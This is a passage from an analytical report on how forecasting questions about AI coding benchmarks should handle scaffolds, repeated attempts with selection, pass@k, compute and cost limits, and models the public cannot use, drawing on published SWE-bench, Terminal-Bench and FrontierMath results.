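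Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) present opposing evidence in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They ran three newer models on all 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, using mini-SWE-agent and two other general-purpose scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the results of both experiments. It lists the scaffolds in the order bare, improved and full for the first experiment, and mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode for the second.

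| Tasks | Model | Scores in the three scaffolds | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | GLM-5.1 | 52.5%, 56.5%, 65.5% | 13.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | GPT-5.4 | 55.0%, 58.5%, 63.5% | 8.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Kimi K2.6 | 52.0%, 59.0%, 60.5% | 8.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | GLM-5.3 | 95.6%, 96.6%, 96.4% | 0.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | Kimi K3 | 97.5%, 96.0%, 97.7% | 1.7 |
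| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | Inkling | 89.9%, 84.1%, 91.6% | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between scaffolds was statistically significant. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi than in the other two scaffolds. Dan and colleagues calculate that the choice of scaffold explains 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solves its task, and the choice of model explains 2.7%.

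The 0.3% and the 7.8 are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues measured variance among average scores and Dan and colleagues measured it among individual passes and failures. Most of the variation in individual results comes from differences in task difficulty (32%) and from inconsistent results on the same task, so the scaffold's share is bound to be small. The same calculation applied to Zhang and colleagues' averages gives the scaffold a share of only about 0.7%, even though the full scaffold scored 10 points higher than the bare one. A scaffold that explains less than 1% of the variance in individual outcomes can therefore still change how a forecasting question resolves.

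The two experiments still disagree when they use the same measure, but by less. Zhang and colleagues' method gives a ratio of about 0.22 for Dan and colleagues' nine scores, which means the models varied more than the scaffolds. Much of the variation between models comes from Inkling, which scored roughly 5 to 12 points below the others in every scaffold. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength, and without Inkling the ratio rises to about 0.8. However, that figure depends on differences so small that most could be chance.

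The choice of models and scaffolds pushed the two ratios in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues picked models with nearly identical scores on a coding leaderboard, which kept model variance low, and designed their scaffolds to be very different. The bare one lacked even basic error handling. Dan and colleagues compared three working scaffolds that people use. Neither ratio applies to AI systems in general, and Zhang and colleagues say theirs is not universal.

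The models also differ in how much room their scores have to improve. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, so no other scaffold could have added more than 2.5 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, the spreads grow to about 2 points for GLM-5.3, 8 for Kimi K3 and 22 for Inkling. One task is worth about 2 points in a set this small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that the scaffold's effect looks smaller than it is when scores are high.

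Zhang and colleagues' setup may also have held the models back, because it stopped each run after 50 steps and limited the length of each response. Even in the full scaffold, Kimi K2.6 scored 60.5% and GLM-5.1 scored 65.5%, while Vals AI found about 76% for both in mini-SWE-agent on the whole benchmark. The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain all of this gap of 11 to 16 points, since the 100 tasks had about the same mix of difficulty as the full 500. Some of the full scaffold's apparent benefit may have come from making up for the limits on steps and response length, which a simpler scaffold with looser limits would not have needed to do.

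The experiments are therefore compatible. The scaffold makes a large difference when it suits the model badly, the model is relatively weak, or limits are tight. It makes little difference for a strong model that already solves nearly everything in a competent scaffold. Dan and colleagues did not compare any developer's own product with a minimal scaffold, but the results from Vals AI and SWE-Serve suggest that the newest models gain little from such a product.

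Training may explain why. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors, which earlier models needed a scaffold's help to do. Zhang and colleagues doubt that better models will make scaffolds unimportant, and point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, instead of removing them. But a company may keep a feature because it makes the product faster, cheaper or safer to use. Recent scores on short, automatically marked repair tasks suggest that models now do much of the scaffold's work themselves.

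### A fixed scaffold or an open one?

A fixed scaffold is the better choice for a question about which model is best. If every model gets the same tools and instructions, a company can't win by building more elaborate software around a weaker model. Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent for this reason, though it acknowledges that a better scaffold might exist for any given model. But such a test doesn't measure the quality of the scaffolds people use, as Willison pointed out about the SWE-bench leaderboard.

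However, a fixed scaffold still favours some models over others. A command line, for example, favours models fluent in command-line tools, and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost 15 points in one. The ranking can also depend on which scaffold the tester picks. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. Three of those reversals involved a lead of half a point, or one solved attempt in 200, so the count of six overstates how unstable the ranking is.

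An open rule, which counts the highest valid score in any scaffold, suits a question about what AI can do. If some system reaches 90% on a benchmark, AI can reach 90%, whoever wrote the software around the model. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of current ability, and a standard scaffold for comparing models. But an open rule should not require a product. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, so it would have passed an 80% threshold under an open rule but failed if only the Codex score had counted.

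The main danger of an open rule is that developers can adapt a scaffold to the benchmark until the score no longer reflects general ability. Trying many scaffolds and publishing only the best result also lets luck raise the score. In the extreme case, the scaffold does the whole task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind the 7.8 ratio, examined a data-extraction benchmark whose scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The marking was also faulty because it checked the answer's form but not its content. When the researchers corrected the marking and left the decisions to the models, scores ranged from zero to 0.974 out of 1.

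Nobody has reported a scaffold that can repair software bugs without a model, so this extreme is unlikely on SWE-bench. The usual gain from a better scaffold is also shrinking on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 5 already solves 97% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and a better scaffold could add at most three points. Whether the rule fixes the scaffold or leaves it open matters more on harder benchmarks, for smaller models, and when the threshold is within a few points of the current score.

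## When do several attempts count as one answer?

Several attempts can fairly count as one answer if the system chooses which one to submit without using the hidden tests. Companies publish several kinds of score under the same benchmark's name and don't always say which kind they are reporting. AI Digest refused to count OpenAI's highest score of 2024 because it believed, perhaps wrongly, that the submitted attempts had been chosen using the hidden tests.

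Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of the k attempts passes the hidden tests, while in best-of-n with selection the system has to choose which attempt to submit. An AI system can also make several attempts within one long session. For example, the model might write a fix for the kernS bug, find that the function still crashes, try something else, and submit whatever it has at the end.

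A long session counts as one attempt, no matter how many ideas the model discards. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some sessions ran to more than 100 turns, and the model sometimes tried several solutions before submitting. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added an instruction to use tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write tests before attempting the problem. A single-attempt score can therefore include a lot of trial and error. This gives the system no unfair advantage, because human programmers also use trial and error and only one patch is graded.

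A pass@k figure is not a score in the same sense. Anthropic included a pass@k curve in its research on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, but Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) warns that this curve "is not an actual evaluation result".

### How a system chooses among its own patches

The system often starts selection by running the project's existing tests on every patch and dropping any patch that breaks something. On SWE-bench this covers much of the grading, since most pass-to-pass tests are probably already in the project. But these tests passed before the bug was fixed, so even a patch that changed nothing would pass them, and they can't show whether a patch fixes the bug.

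*Tests that the model writes* can fill some of this gap. For kernS, a test of the crashing input would do so. But a model that has misunderstood an issue may write a test that repeats the mistake, and then reject the only correct patch.

A *scoring model* reads the remaining patches and estimates how likely each is to be correct. It can detect faults that no available test covers, but it can also rank a convincing but incorrect patch above a correct one.

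*Voting* picks the most common answer. This is simple for mathematics problems, where correct solutions end in the same number, but two correct patches may share almost no code. A coding system can instead run all its patches against a shared set of tests and favour those that pass the most. Voting fails when most attempts make the same mistake, such as when seven of ten patches share one wrong idea and the other three are correct.

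*CodeMonkeys* (2025) describes a system that combines several of these methods. The model writes each patch together with a script for testing it, and revises both. After many such sessions on the same task, the system uses the model-written tests to vote on the patches. A final session examines the leading candidates and picks one.

On SWE-bench Verified, CodeMonkeys produced at least one correct patch for 69.8% of the tasks. Picking one of its patches at random would have solved 45.8%, and its full selection method solved 57.4%. The run cost about $2,300, or $4.60 per task.

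A selected score normally lies between the single-attempt score and pass@k, because a random pick is as good, on average, as a single attempt, and a perfect selector would solve every task that had a correct candidate. A bad selector could do worse than random, but a developer would have little reason to use it. CodeMonkeys gained 11.6 of the 24 points between the two scores, or about half. The selector that Chen and colleagues tested in 2021, which used only the model's own probabilities, gained about a sixth of the gap. When at least one candidate patch was correct, CodeMonkeys picked a correct one 82% of the time, compared with 66% for a random pick.

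The candidates don't have to come from the same model. The CodeMonkeys team also applied its selection method to patches from leading systems on the SWE-bench leaderboard and solved 66.2% of the tasks, more than the best of those systems had solved alone. In ByteDance's Trae, which uses a similar idea, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all write patches, a tester agent removes those that fail relevant existing tests, and a selector agent chooses from the rest. ByteDance states that Trae uses no knowledge of the hidden tests or of which existing tests the marker will run. Its submission can therefore fairly be called one answer, but it might still not count for a question that excludes ensembles, as one Manifold market did.

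### Scores with and without extra attempts

Anthropic published two scores for each of four models in 2025. The appendix to *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) describes the method. For the ordinary score, the model worked on each task in a single session with a few simple tools. For the "high compute" score, Anthropic ran several sessions in parallel, discarded patches that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose from the rest. Anthropic states that this procedure used no information from the hidden tests. *Introducing Claude 4* describes nearly the same procedure for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic used it again for Sonnet 4.5, whose ordinary score is the average of ten runs.

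OpenAI published a different pair of scores for codex-1, a version of o3 trained for software engineering. *Your Robot Dev Team*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 72.1% in one try and 83.8% in eight (a pass@8 score). OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) adds that the company left out 23 tasks its machines could not run.

| System | Single attempt | Best-of-n with selection | At least one correct |
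|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMonkeys | 45.8% (random pick) | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 489 tasks | 63.7% | 70.3% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | Not given |
| o3, high effort | 69.7% | Not given | 83.6% (8 tries) |
| codex-1 | 72.1% | Not given | 83.8% (8 tries) |

Selection added 4.8 to 7.5 points to the Claude scores, reducing the number of failed tasks by roughly a fifth to a quarter. Anthropic didn't publish the number of parallel sessions, so outsiders can't calculate what those points cost. Interconnects pointed out that customers couldn't use the method in Anthropic's products when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

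A pass@k score can hide an improvement. Codex-1 was 2.4 points ahead of o3 on a single try but only 0.2 points ahead after eight. Its extra training seems to have made it more reliable on tasks that o3 could already solve sometimes, rather than able to solve many new ones. Someone who asks for only one patch would still benefit from that.

Suppose a forecasting question had been whether any AI system would reach 80% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of May 2025. On these figures, it would have resolved YES if codex-1's pass@8 score or Sonnet 4's selected score counted, and NO if only single attempts counted, because the highest single-attempt score in the table at that time was 72.7%.

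Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% when one answer was selected from several attempts at each task. That score would have made a question with a 70% threshold hard to resolve, because it covers only the 489 tasks that ran on Anthropic's machines. For its main single-attempt score, Anthropic counted the other 11 tasks as failures to match the official leaderboard's method. Doing the same here would lower the 70.3% to about 68.8%.

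It is unclear how AI Digest treats scores selected from several attempts. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues put the record at 70%, which could be either Claude 3.7 Sonnet's selected 70.3% or o3's single-attempt score of just under 70%. The final value was 80.9%, although Anthropic had already published 82.0% for Sonnet 4.5 with selection. AI Digest must have rejected or overlooked that score, even though its rule seems to permit selection if the cost is low enough. The 1.1-point difference did not change the winning band on Manifold.

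Selecting among several attempts may also explain part of the gap between DeepSeek's and Epoch AI's scores for R1-0528, although the gap looks like the effect of a scaffold. DeepSeek used Agentless, which Anthropic notes can generate 40 patches and use existing tests to reject bad ones. If DeepSeek used that feature, the two scores reflect different numbers of attempts as well as different tools.

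### Was o3's 71.7% a single attempt?

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, while the AI Digest survey was open, and released it in April 2025. InfoQ's *OpenAI Announces ‘o3’ Reasoning Model* reports that o3 reached 71.7% "accuracy" on SWE-bench Verified, more than 20 points above o1. "Accuracy" would normally mean a single-attempt score.

Binksmith and colleagues excluded o3's result because they believed it was a pass@5 score. Their rule excludes such scores, but they cited no evidence that this was one.

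Other accounts differ. *CodeMonkeys* treats o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench as a single-attempt score. Epoch AI's analysis of the same survey uses it as the starting level for forecasts made after the announcement, without a caveat about repeated attempts. Interconnects reports that OpenAI employees said o3 used a learned verifier to choose answers, at least for coding. If that applied to the SWE-bench run, the score came from selecting one of several attempts (best-of-n), which AI Digest's written rule doesn't clearly forbid.

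OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, published in January 2025, makes pass@5 look unlikely. It describes SWE-bench runs in which most models got five tries at each task, and OpenAI averaged the results to estimate pass@1 instead of taking the best. OpenAI gives almost the same reason for this choice as AI Digest does, which is that a real engineer doesn't know the correct tests in advance. A reader could easily mistake "five tries" for "best of five", but there is no evidence that AI Digest did, and the card does not describe the December run of o3.

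OpenAI's averaging slightly inflated scores because it ignored tries that produced no patch, unless none of the tries produced one. If a model wrote three patches in five tries and two were correct, it got 67% for that task. A strict single-attempt estimate would count all five tries and give 40%.

The later scores also suggest that AI Digest was wrong about o3, though it was probably right about the principle. The o3 that OpenAI tested alongside codex-1 scored 69.7% with one attempt and 83.6% with eight. If 71.7% had been the December model's best of five, and extra attempts had helped it about as much, its single-attempt score would have been around 60%. OpenAI would then have had to raise that score by roughly ten points before the release. That is possible, since the released model wasn't identical to the one announced, but a single-attempt score of about 70% both times is a simpler explanation.

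The survey could also have recorded o3's SWE-bench score provisionally, as it did with o3's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It listed that score as 24% with an asterisk, because the cost of the run was uncertain and the figure was an estimate. With a similar note on the SWE-bench score, forecasters would have known what was in doubt.

The exclusion didn't affect the survey's final answer, because other systems had passed 71.7% by the end of 2025. But it would have decided the outcome of a question about whether AI would reach 70% by the end of 2024.

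### When contestants can see their scores

AI Digest accepted repeated attempts on RE-Bench because the human contestants could see their scores too. A typical task is to make a program run faster or reduce a model's error, and contestants can measure their progress as they go.

The survey still required the AI system to cost no more than humans. Binksmith and colleagues give their estimates as scores, where 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

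| Contestant | Attempts | Score | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | Best of 128, 30 minutes each | 0.61 | $1,300 |
| o1-preview | Best of 16, two hours each | 0.60 | $600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older version | Best of 128, 30 minutes each | 0.39 | $1,500 |
| Median human | One run of eight hours | 0.66 | $1,500 |
| Several humans | Best of eight runs, eight hours each | 1.27 | $10,000 |

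The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 64 hours of attempts to come close to the median human's eight-hour score, but cost slightly less. Binksmith and colleagues warn that they calculated human costs using the best of several runs, and that paying highly skilled people for one longer run might be cheaper. A person at the 90th percentile scored 1.22 in eight hours, twice as much as Claude.

METR later reported that o4-mini, with a total time budget of 32 hours, did better on average than the median human over five of the tasks. A limit on total time allows either a few long attempts or many short ones, so the number of attempts no longer needs its own rule.

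A system that writes many programs for a programming contest usually has to choose which ones to submit. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a competition for school students, contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and receive a score for each. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports how a version of OpenAI's o1, specially trained for programming, did on the 2024 problems. Like the students, the system had ten hours for six problems. It wrote many programs for each problem and chose 50 using the public tests, its own tests and a scoring model.

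OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, which put it at the 49th percentile of contestants. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned 156 points on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362 points without selecting among its programs, enough for a gold medal. Based on these results, a question about whether AI could win gold at the 2024 olympiad would have resolved differently under the two limits. OpenAI later reported that o3 had scored about 396 points within the normal limit.

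### Is a programmer's knowledge the right test?

A reasonable rule for all these cases is that several attempts count as one answer if the method for choosing among them uses only what a working programmer would have access to. This rule allows the selection methods in CodeMonkeys and Anthropic's high-compute runs. It also allows pass@k on RE-Bench, but not on SWE-bench.

A fair rule must also limit how many answers a system can have marked. When allowed 10,000 submissions in the olympiad example, OpenAI's system received the same kind of feedback as the students, but could receive it 200 times as often. The limit doesn't need to cover drafts that a system writes and discards privately, because they provide no information about the official tests.

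One objection is that the principle is too strict, because people who use coding tools can try again when a patch doesn't work. Verdent, which sells a coding agent, gives this reason for reporting pass@3 beside pass@1 in its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, and presents pass@3 as the gain from a practical number of retries. But a user who asks for another patch must first read the previous one, try it and notice that it is wrong. Pass@3 leaves out that work, and it reflects the user's results only if the user judges patches as accurately as the hidden tests do. It is better evidence about a programmer and a tool working together than about what the tool can do alone.

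A related complaint is that human programmers can often revise a pull request after a project's maintainer asks for changes. On SWE-bench, the first patch is final, which makes the test harsher than ordinary work. But pass@k is a poor remedy, because it lets a system submit unrelated guesses without responding to any criticism.

Pass@k also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-bench's tests are often too weak to catch a patch that leaves the issue unresolved. Suppose a model can't solve a task, but each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes. Its expected single-attempt score on that task is 5%, and its pass@10 is about 40%. Selecting one attempt without the hidden tests reduces this problem because the choice can't depend on which wrong patches pass them.

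The maintainers' review in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) supports the same concern. It covered patches from five AI models for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the 500 tasks. It did not compare pass@k with selection, so it can't show how much repeated attempts worsen the problem.

Outsiders also can't easily check what information a selector draws on. A scoring model trained on the public human fixes could give high scores to patches that resemble them. It would then act partly as an oracle, even without access to the hidden tests during the run. There is no evidence that this happened with Anthropic's scoring model, but the model is internal, so forecasters have to rely on the company's description.

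A ban on all selection would be even harder to enforce. A company can build parallel attempts and a selector into its product, so a customer sends one request and gets one patch. Interconnects cites reporting that OpenAI's o1 Pro already searched over parallel outputs in some way. An independent tester who ran such a product once per task would record a single-attempt score without knowing how many drafts the system had discarded. The tester can still make sure that the system has no access to the hidden tests and that only one patch per task is graded.

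## How much computing, time and money may a run use?

Few forecasting questions about coding benchmarks set an inference budget, although the budget can change a score more than the scaffold does. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 40.9% of the SWE-Serve tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 75.5% at its highest, with one attempt per task and the same minimal scaffold. Most independent testers now set limits that the strongest models rarely reach. AI Digest's rule, which ties the budget to a human's wages, is much harder to apply because outsiders often don't know what a run cost.

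### Six ways to limit a run

A *token limit* caps the text that a model reads and writes. The scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so token use grows with the square of the number of steps, as Epoch AI explains. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 100-step run adds 200,000 tokens of new text, but the model rereads about 10 million tokens of old text. Doubling the run to 200 steps doubles the new text and quadruples the rereading. Rereading from a cache is cheap, which is presumably why Epoch AI allows ten times as many cached tokens as other tokens.

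A *turn limit* stops a run after a fixed number of steps. The 11 models that Williams and colleagues tested on SWE-Serve averaged between 63 and 184 steps per run at their best settings. The 50-step limit in Zhang and colleagues' scaffold experiment would have cut many of those runs short.

Whether a model finishes within a *time limit* depends partly on the hardware that runs it. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 64% on SWE-Serve, but Kimi K3 averaged 100 minutes per task and Terra averaged 26. Williams and colleagues chose the hardware for Kimi K3, and faster hardware would have shortened its runs.

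The *reasoning-effort setting* adjusts how much a model thinks. It strongly affects how many tokens the model uses, but it isn't a strict limit. *Machine resources* are the memory and processors available to the programs the model runs. If a program needs more memory than the container allows, the container may shut down in the middle of the task.

A *money limit* depends on prices as well as tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra each scored 64% and wrote a similar number of tokens per task (65,000 and 61,000), but Luna cost $0.95 per task and Terra $5.06. A limit on output tokens would affect them almost equally, while a $2 limit would stop Terra on a typical task but not Luna.

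### How much a higher effort setting adds

Williams and colleagues ran five models on SWE-Serve at five effort settings. These are the single-attempt scores for four of them:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.0% | 44.7% | 49.1% | 52.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.4% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 72.3% | 75.5% |
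| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.1% | 55.3% | 57.9% | 64.2% | 61.0% |

Sol would pass a 70% threshold only at maximum effort, while Opus 5 would pass at high effort. The two models tie at maximum effort but are almost 20 points apart at low effort, so the answer to a question about which company has the best coding model could also depend on the effort setting.

Opus 5 gained little from the most expensive settings. Raising the setting from high to maximum increased its average cost from $9.89 to $17.40 per attempt and produced three more successes in 159 attempts, or about $400 per extra success. A difference of three could easily be chance. Sol and Terra made some of their largest gains at the top setting, so they might have scored higher with more computing.

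Small effects are hard to detect without repeated runs. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

Failed attempts also tend to use more tokens than successful ones. In the scaffold comparison by Dan and colleagues, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run by the same model in the same scaffold. Raising an already generous limit would therefore mostly prolong failures, although it might turn a few of them into successes.

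### Memory can change a score too

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that an AI system carries out through a command line. Version 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

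Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced machine errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Removing the limit entirely added almost four more points, but machine errors fell by only another 1.6 points, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of this gain. With more memory, the model could also use methods that were impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing large data-science packages, and under strict limits they ran out of memory before writing any code. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch, which needed much less memory.

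Going from strict enforcement to no limit raised the score by six points in total. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and the effect there was smaller. On 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the test setups are documented and matched.

Poorly chosen resources can also make a task unfair. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench changed 28 of the 89 tasks, and Terminal-Bench (2026) lists resource mismatches among the causes of failure that, once fixed, led to the largest improvements. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that the changes raised the scores of 19 systems by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. These faults would therefore have been more likely to affect a forecasting question with a fixed score threshold than one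 about which system was best.

### Do the limits now in use make a difference?

Time limits are part of the test on Terminal-Bench, and its *Submitting to the Leaderboard* required everyone to use the defaults. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a score for its agent OB-1 that seemed to put it in first place. OpenBlock had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although the default for most was five minutes. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three.

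The organisers removed the score, and OB-1 returned to first place after OpenBlock reran it with the correct limits. The organisers accepted at the time that OpenBlock had acted in good faith, but Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* later listed the changed limits as cheating. For version 2.1, Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, the guide to the software that checks submissions, prohibits custom time and resource limits.

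Terminal-Bench 4.0 has much looser limits. Its developers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. The benchmark now allows eight hours per task, which the most capable models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

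| Test | Limit per task | How often systems reached it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, run by Epoch AI | 2 million uncached and 20 million cached tokens | Only when something went wrong, such as a loop |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 50 minutes | 78 of 642 Gemini 3.8 Flash runs |
| SWE-Serve | 350 steps and 210 minutes | 42 of 1,749 attempts failed at a limit |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 8 hours | Rarely or never for the most capable models |

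Gemini's score depends on how testers treat runs that reach the time limit. Dan and colleagues marked whatever patch existed after 50 minutes, and 65 of the 78 runs that reached the limit still passed. Gemini scored 94.9%. It would have scored 96.9% if the other 13 runs had all passed with more time, and about 85% if the testers had counted every run that reached the limit as a failure.

Some testers limit each response instead of the whole run. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows 16,384 output tokens for models that don't reason before answering. For reasoning models, it uses the maximum each developer discloses, so reasoning models in the same ranking may have different limits.

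### How many attempts would a human's wages buy?

AI Digest's wage cap varies by task. It is based on the wages of a human who completes "the same task to the same level", according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*.

Suppose a programmer would need one hour for a task and earns $50 an hour, the rate implied by the survey resolver's guess that four hours of a graduate student's time cost $200. If the system may spend the same $50 and each attempt costs $5, it can make ten attempts and submit one of them. If choosing among the attempts costs another $5, it can make only nine.

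The next table uses the same wage and the average costs of four models on SWE-Serve. It assumes that an attempt costs the same however long the task would take a human.

| Model and cost per attempt | Attempts allowed, one-hour task | Attempts allowed, 15-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.95 | 52 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, $5.06 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, $12.26 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5, $17.40 | 2 | 0 |

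In practice, shorter tasks also cost less when AI systems do them. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.92 per SWE-bench Verified task in a minimal scaffold, which is about two minutes' pay at $50 an hour. The cap would therefore rarely exclude a single attempt on that benchmark. It matters mainly for systems that make dozens of attempts and choose among them.

AI Digest seems to have intended the cap to work this way. In the comments on the FrontierMath market, the resolver called majority voting over many answers "fair game" if it cost no more than a human. This suggests that choosing among several attempts without using the hidden tests should also be acceptable on SWE-bench Verified, within the same limit.

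To apply the cap, someone still has to decide which human to hire and estimate how long the work would take and what the system's computing cost. A model that isn't on sale has no public price, and a company's own costs may be well below what it charges customers. The permitted budget also rises with the system's score, because the human must work "to the same level" and a human needs more time to solve harder problems.

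### What did o3's FrontierMath score cost?

When OpenAI announced o3, it gave two results on FrontierMath, about 8% and 25%, with different amounts of computing, but did not give the cost of either. A trader on Manifold asked how the question would resolve if no other information came out, and the resolver tried to work out an answer.

The resolver first estimated that the problems a human would need to solve to score 8% might take a graduate student up to about four hours each, or $200. Reaching 25% might take up to three days per problem, or $1,000. For o3, the resolver started from an Epoch AI employee's remark comparing spending on FrontierMath with spending on another benchmark, ARC-AGI, and guessed $20 per problem for the 8% score and $10,000 for the 25% score.

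The resolver then drew a line between the two human estimates and another between the two o3 estimates, with cost on a logarithmic scale. The lines cross at about $450 per problem and a score of 16%. o3 is cheaper than a human for scores below 16% and more expensive for scores above it.

The resolver soon revised the estimate, after deciding that the employee had probably been comparing total costs, not costs per problem. The resolver also dropped an adjustment for FrontierMath's harder problems. The new guesses for o3 were $7 and $1,200. With the same human costs, the lines cross at about $920 and 24%. The entry that Binksmith and colleagues marked with an asterisk as unconfirmed comes from this revised estimate.

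The 16% and 24% are estimates of what o3 would have scored if OpenAI had spent as much as a human would have cost, and no run of o3 had produced either score. A stricter reader could have rejected the 25% as too expensive and counted only the 8%. The trader who had asked the question guessed the 5–10% band. The three answers fall in three different bands of the same market.

The survey resolved at 40.7%, so o3's cost did not affect the final answer, but it did affect forecasters' starting point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the score at the time of the forecasts as 2.0%, or 24% after o3, and does not mention that the second figure was a guess.

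A similar dispute followed over a 32% score that OpenAI reported for o3-mini. OpenAI had used its own scaffold and more computing than Epoch AI did in its tests. By then Manifold had opened a second market with higher bands. One trader there said the first market had already paid out based on the 32% score. Another objected that the score was more than double Epoch AI's, so the comparison was meaningless. They argued about whether companies' scores are honest, but neither gave a cost, which was needed to apply the rule.

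### Which kind of limit is best?

A question with no limit is the easiest to resolve from published scores. Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025* explicitly accepted systems that run for a week or more. Having no limit suits a question about whether AI can do something at all. But a company can reach a threshold earlier by spending more, so the forecaster has to predict how much companies will spend to set a record.

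A fixed limit, like a fixed scaffold, is better for comparing models but can still favour some of them. For example, a tight memory limit favours programs that use little memory, and a short time limit favours models on fast hardware. Generous limits reduce this problem, and the experience of Epoch AI and Terminal-Bench suggests that they are practical for most models.

The wage cap addresses the more practical question of whether AI can do the work as cheaply as a person, which may be what many forecasters care about most. But the o3 case shows that the answer can depend on guesses about costs that only the developer knows. A fixed limit is safer for a yes-or-no question with a threshold near the current record.

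Scores at several budgets give the most information. In the SWE-Serve results, Opus 5 is far ahead of Sol at low effort and level with it at maximum effort, which a single score would not show. But testing at several budgets is expensive, and a forecasting question must still specify which score counts.

A dollar limit becomes looser as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* sets a default of $300 for each of its 68 mathematics problems. If the price of the same computing halved every year, $300 would buy four times as much after two years. The wage cap would loosen too, because wages don't fall with the price of computing, and the ten attempts in the one-hour example would become 40. Forecasting a question that has a dollar limit and closes several years from now therefore partly means forecasting prices. A token limit doesn't loosen as prices fall, but it can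 become too tight if later models reason for longer.

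## Does a system count if the public cannot use it?

Most forecasting questions about coding benchmarks don't say whether a model counts if the public cannot use it, which mattered in 2026. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected organisations could use. The first publicly available model to pass 90% seems to have come nine weeks later, and Anthropic had to withdraw it after three days because of US export controls.

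### From rumour to release

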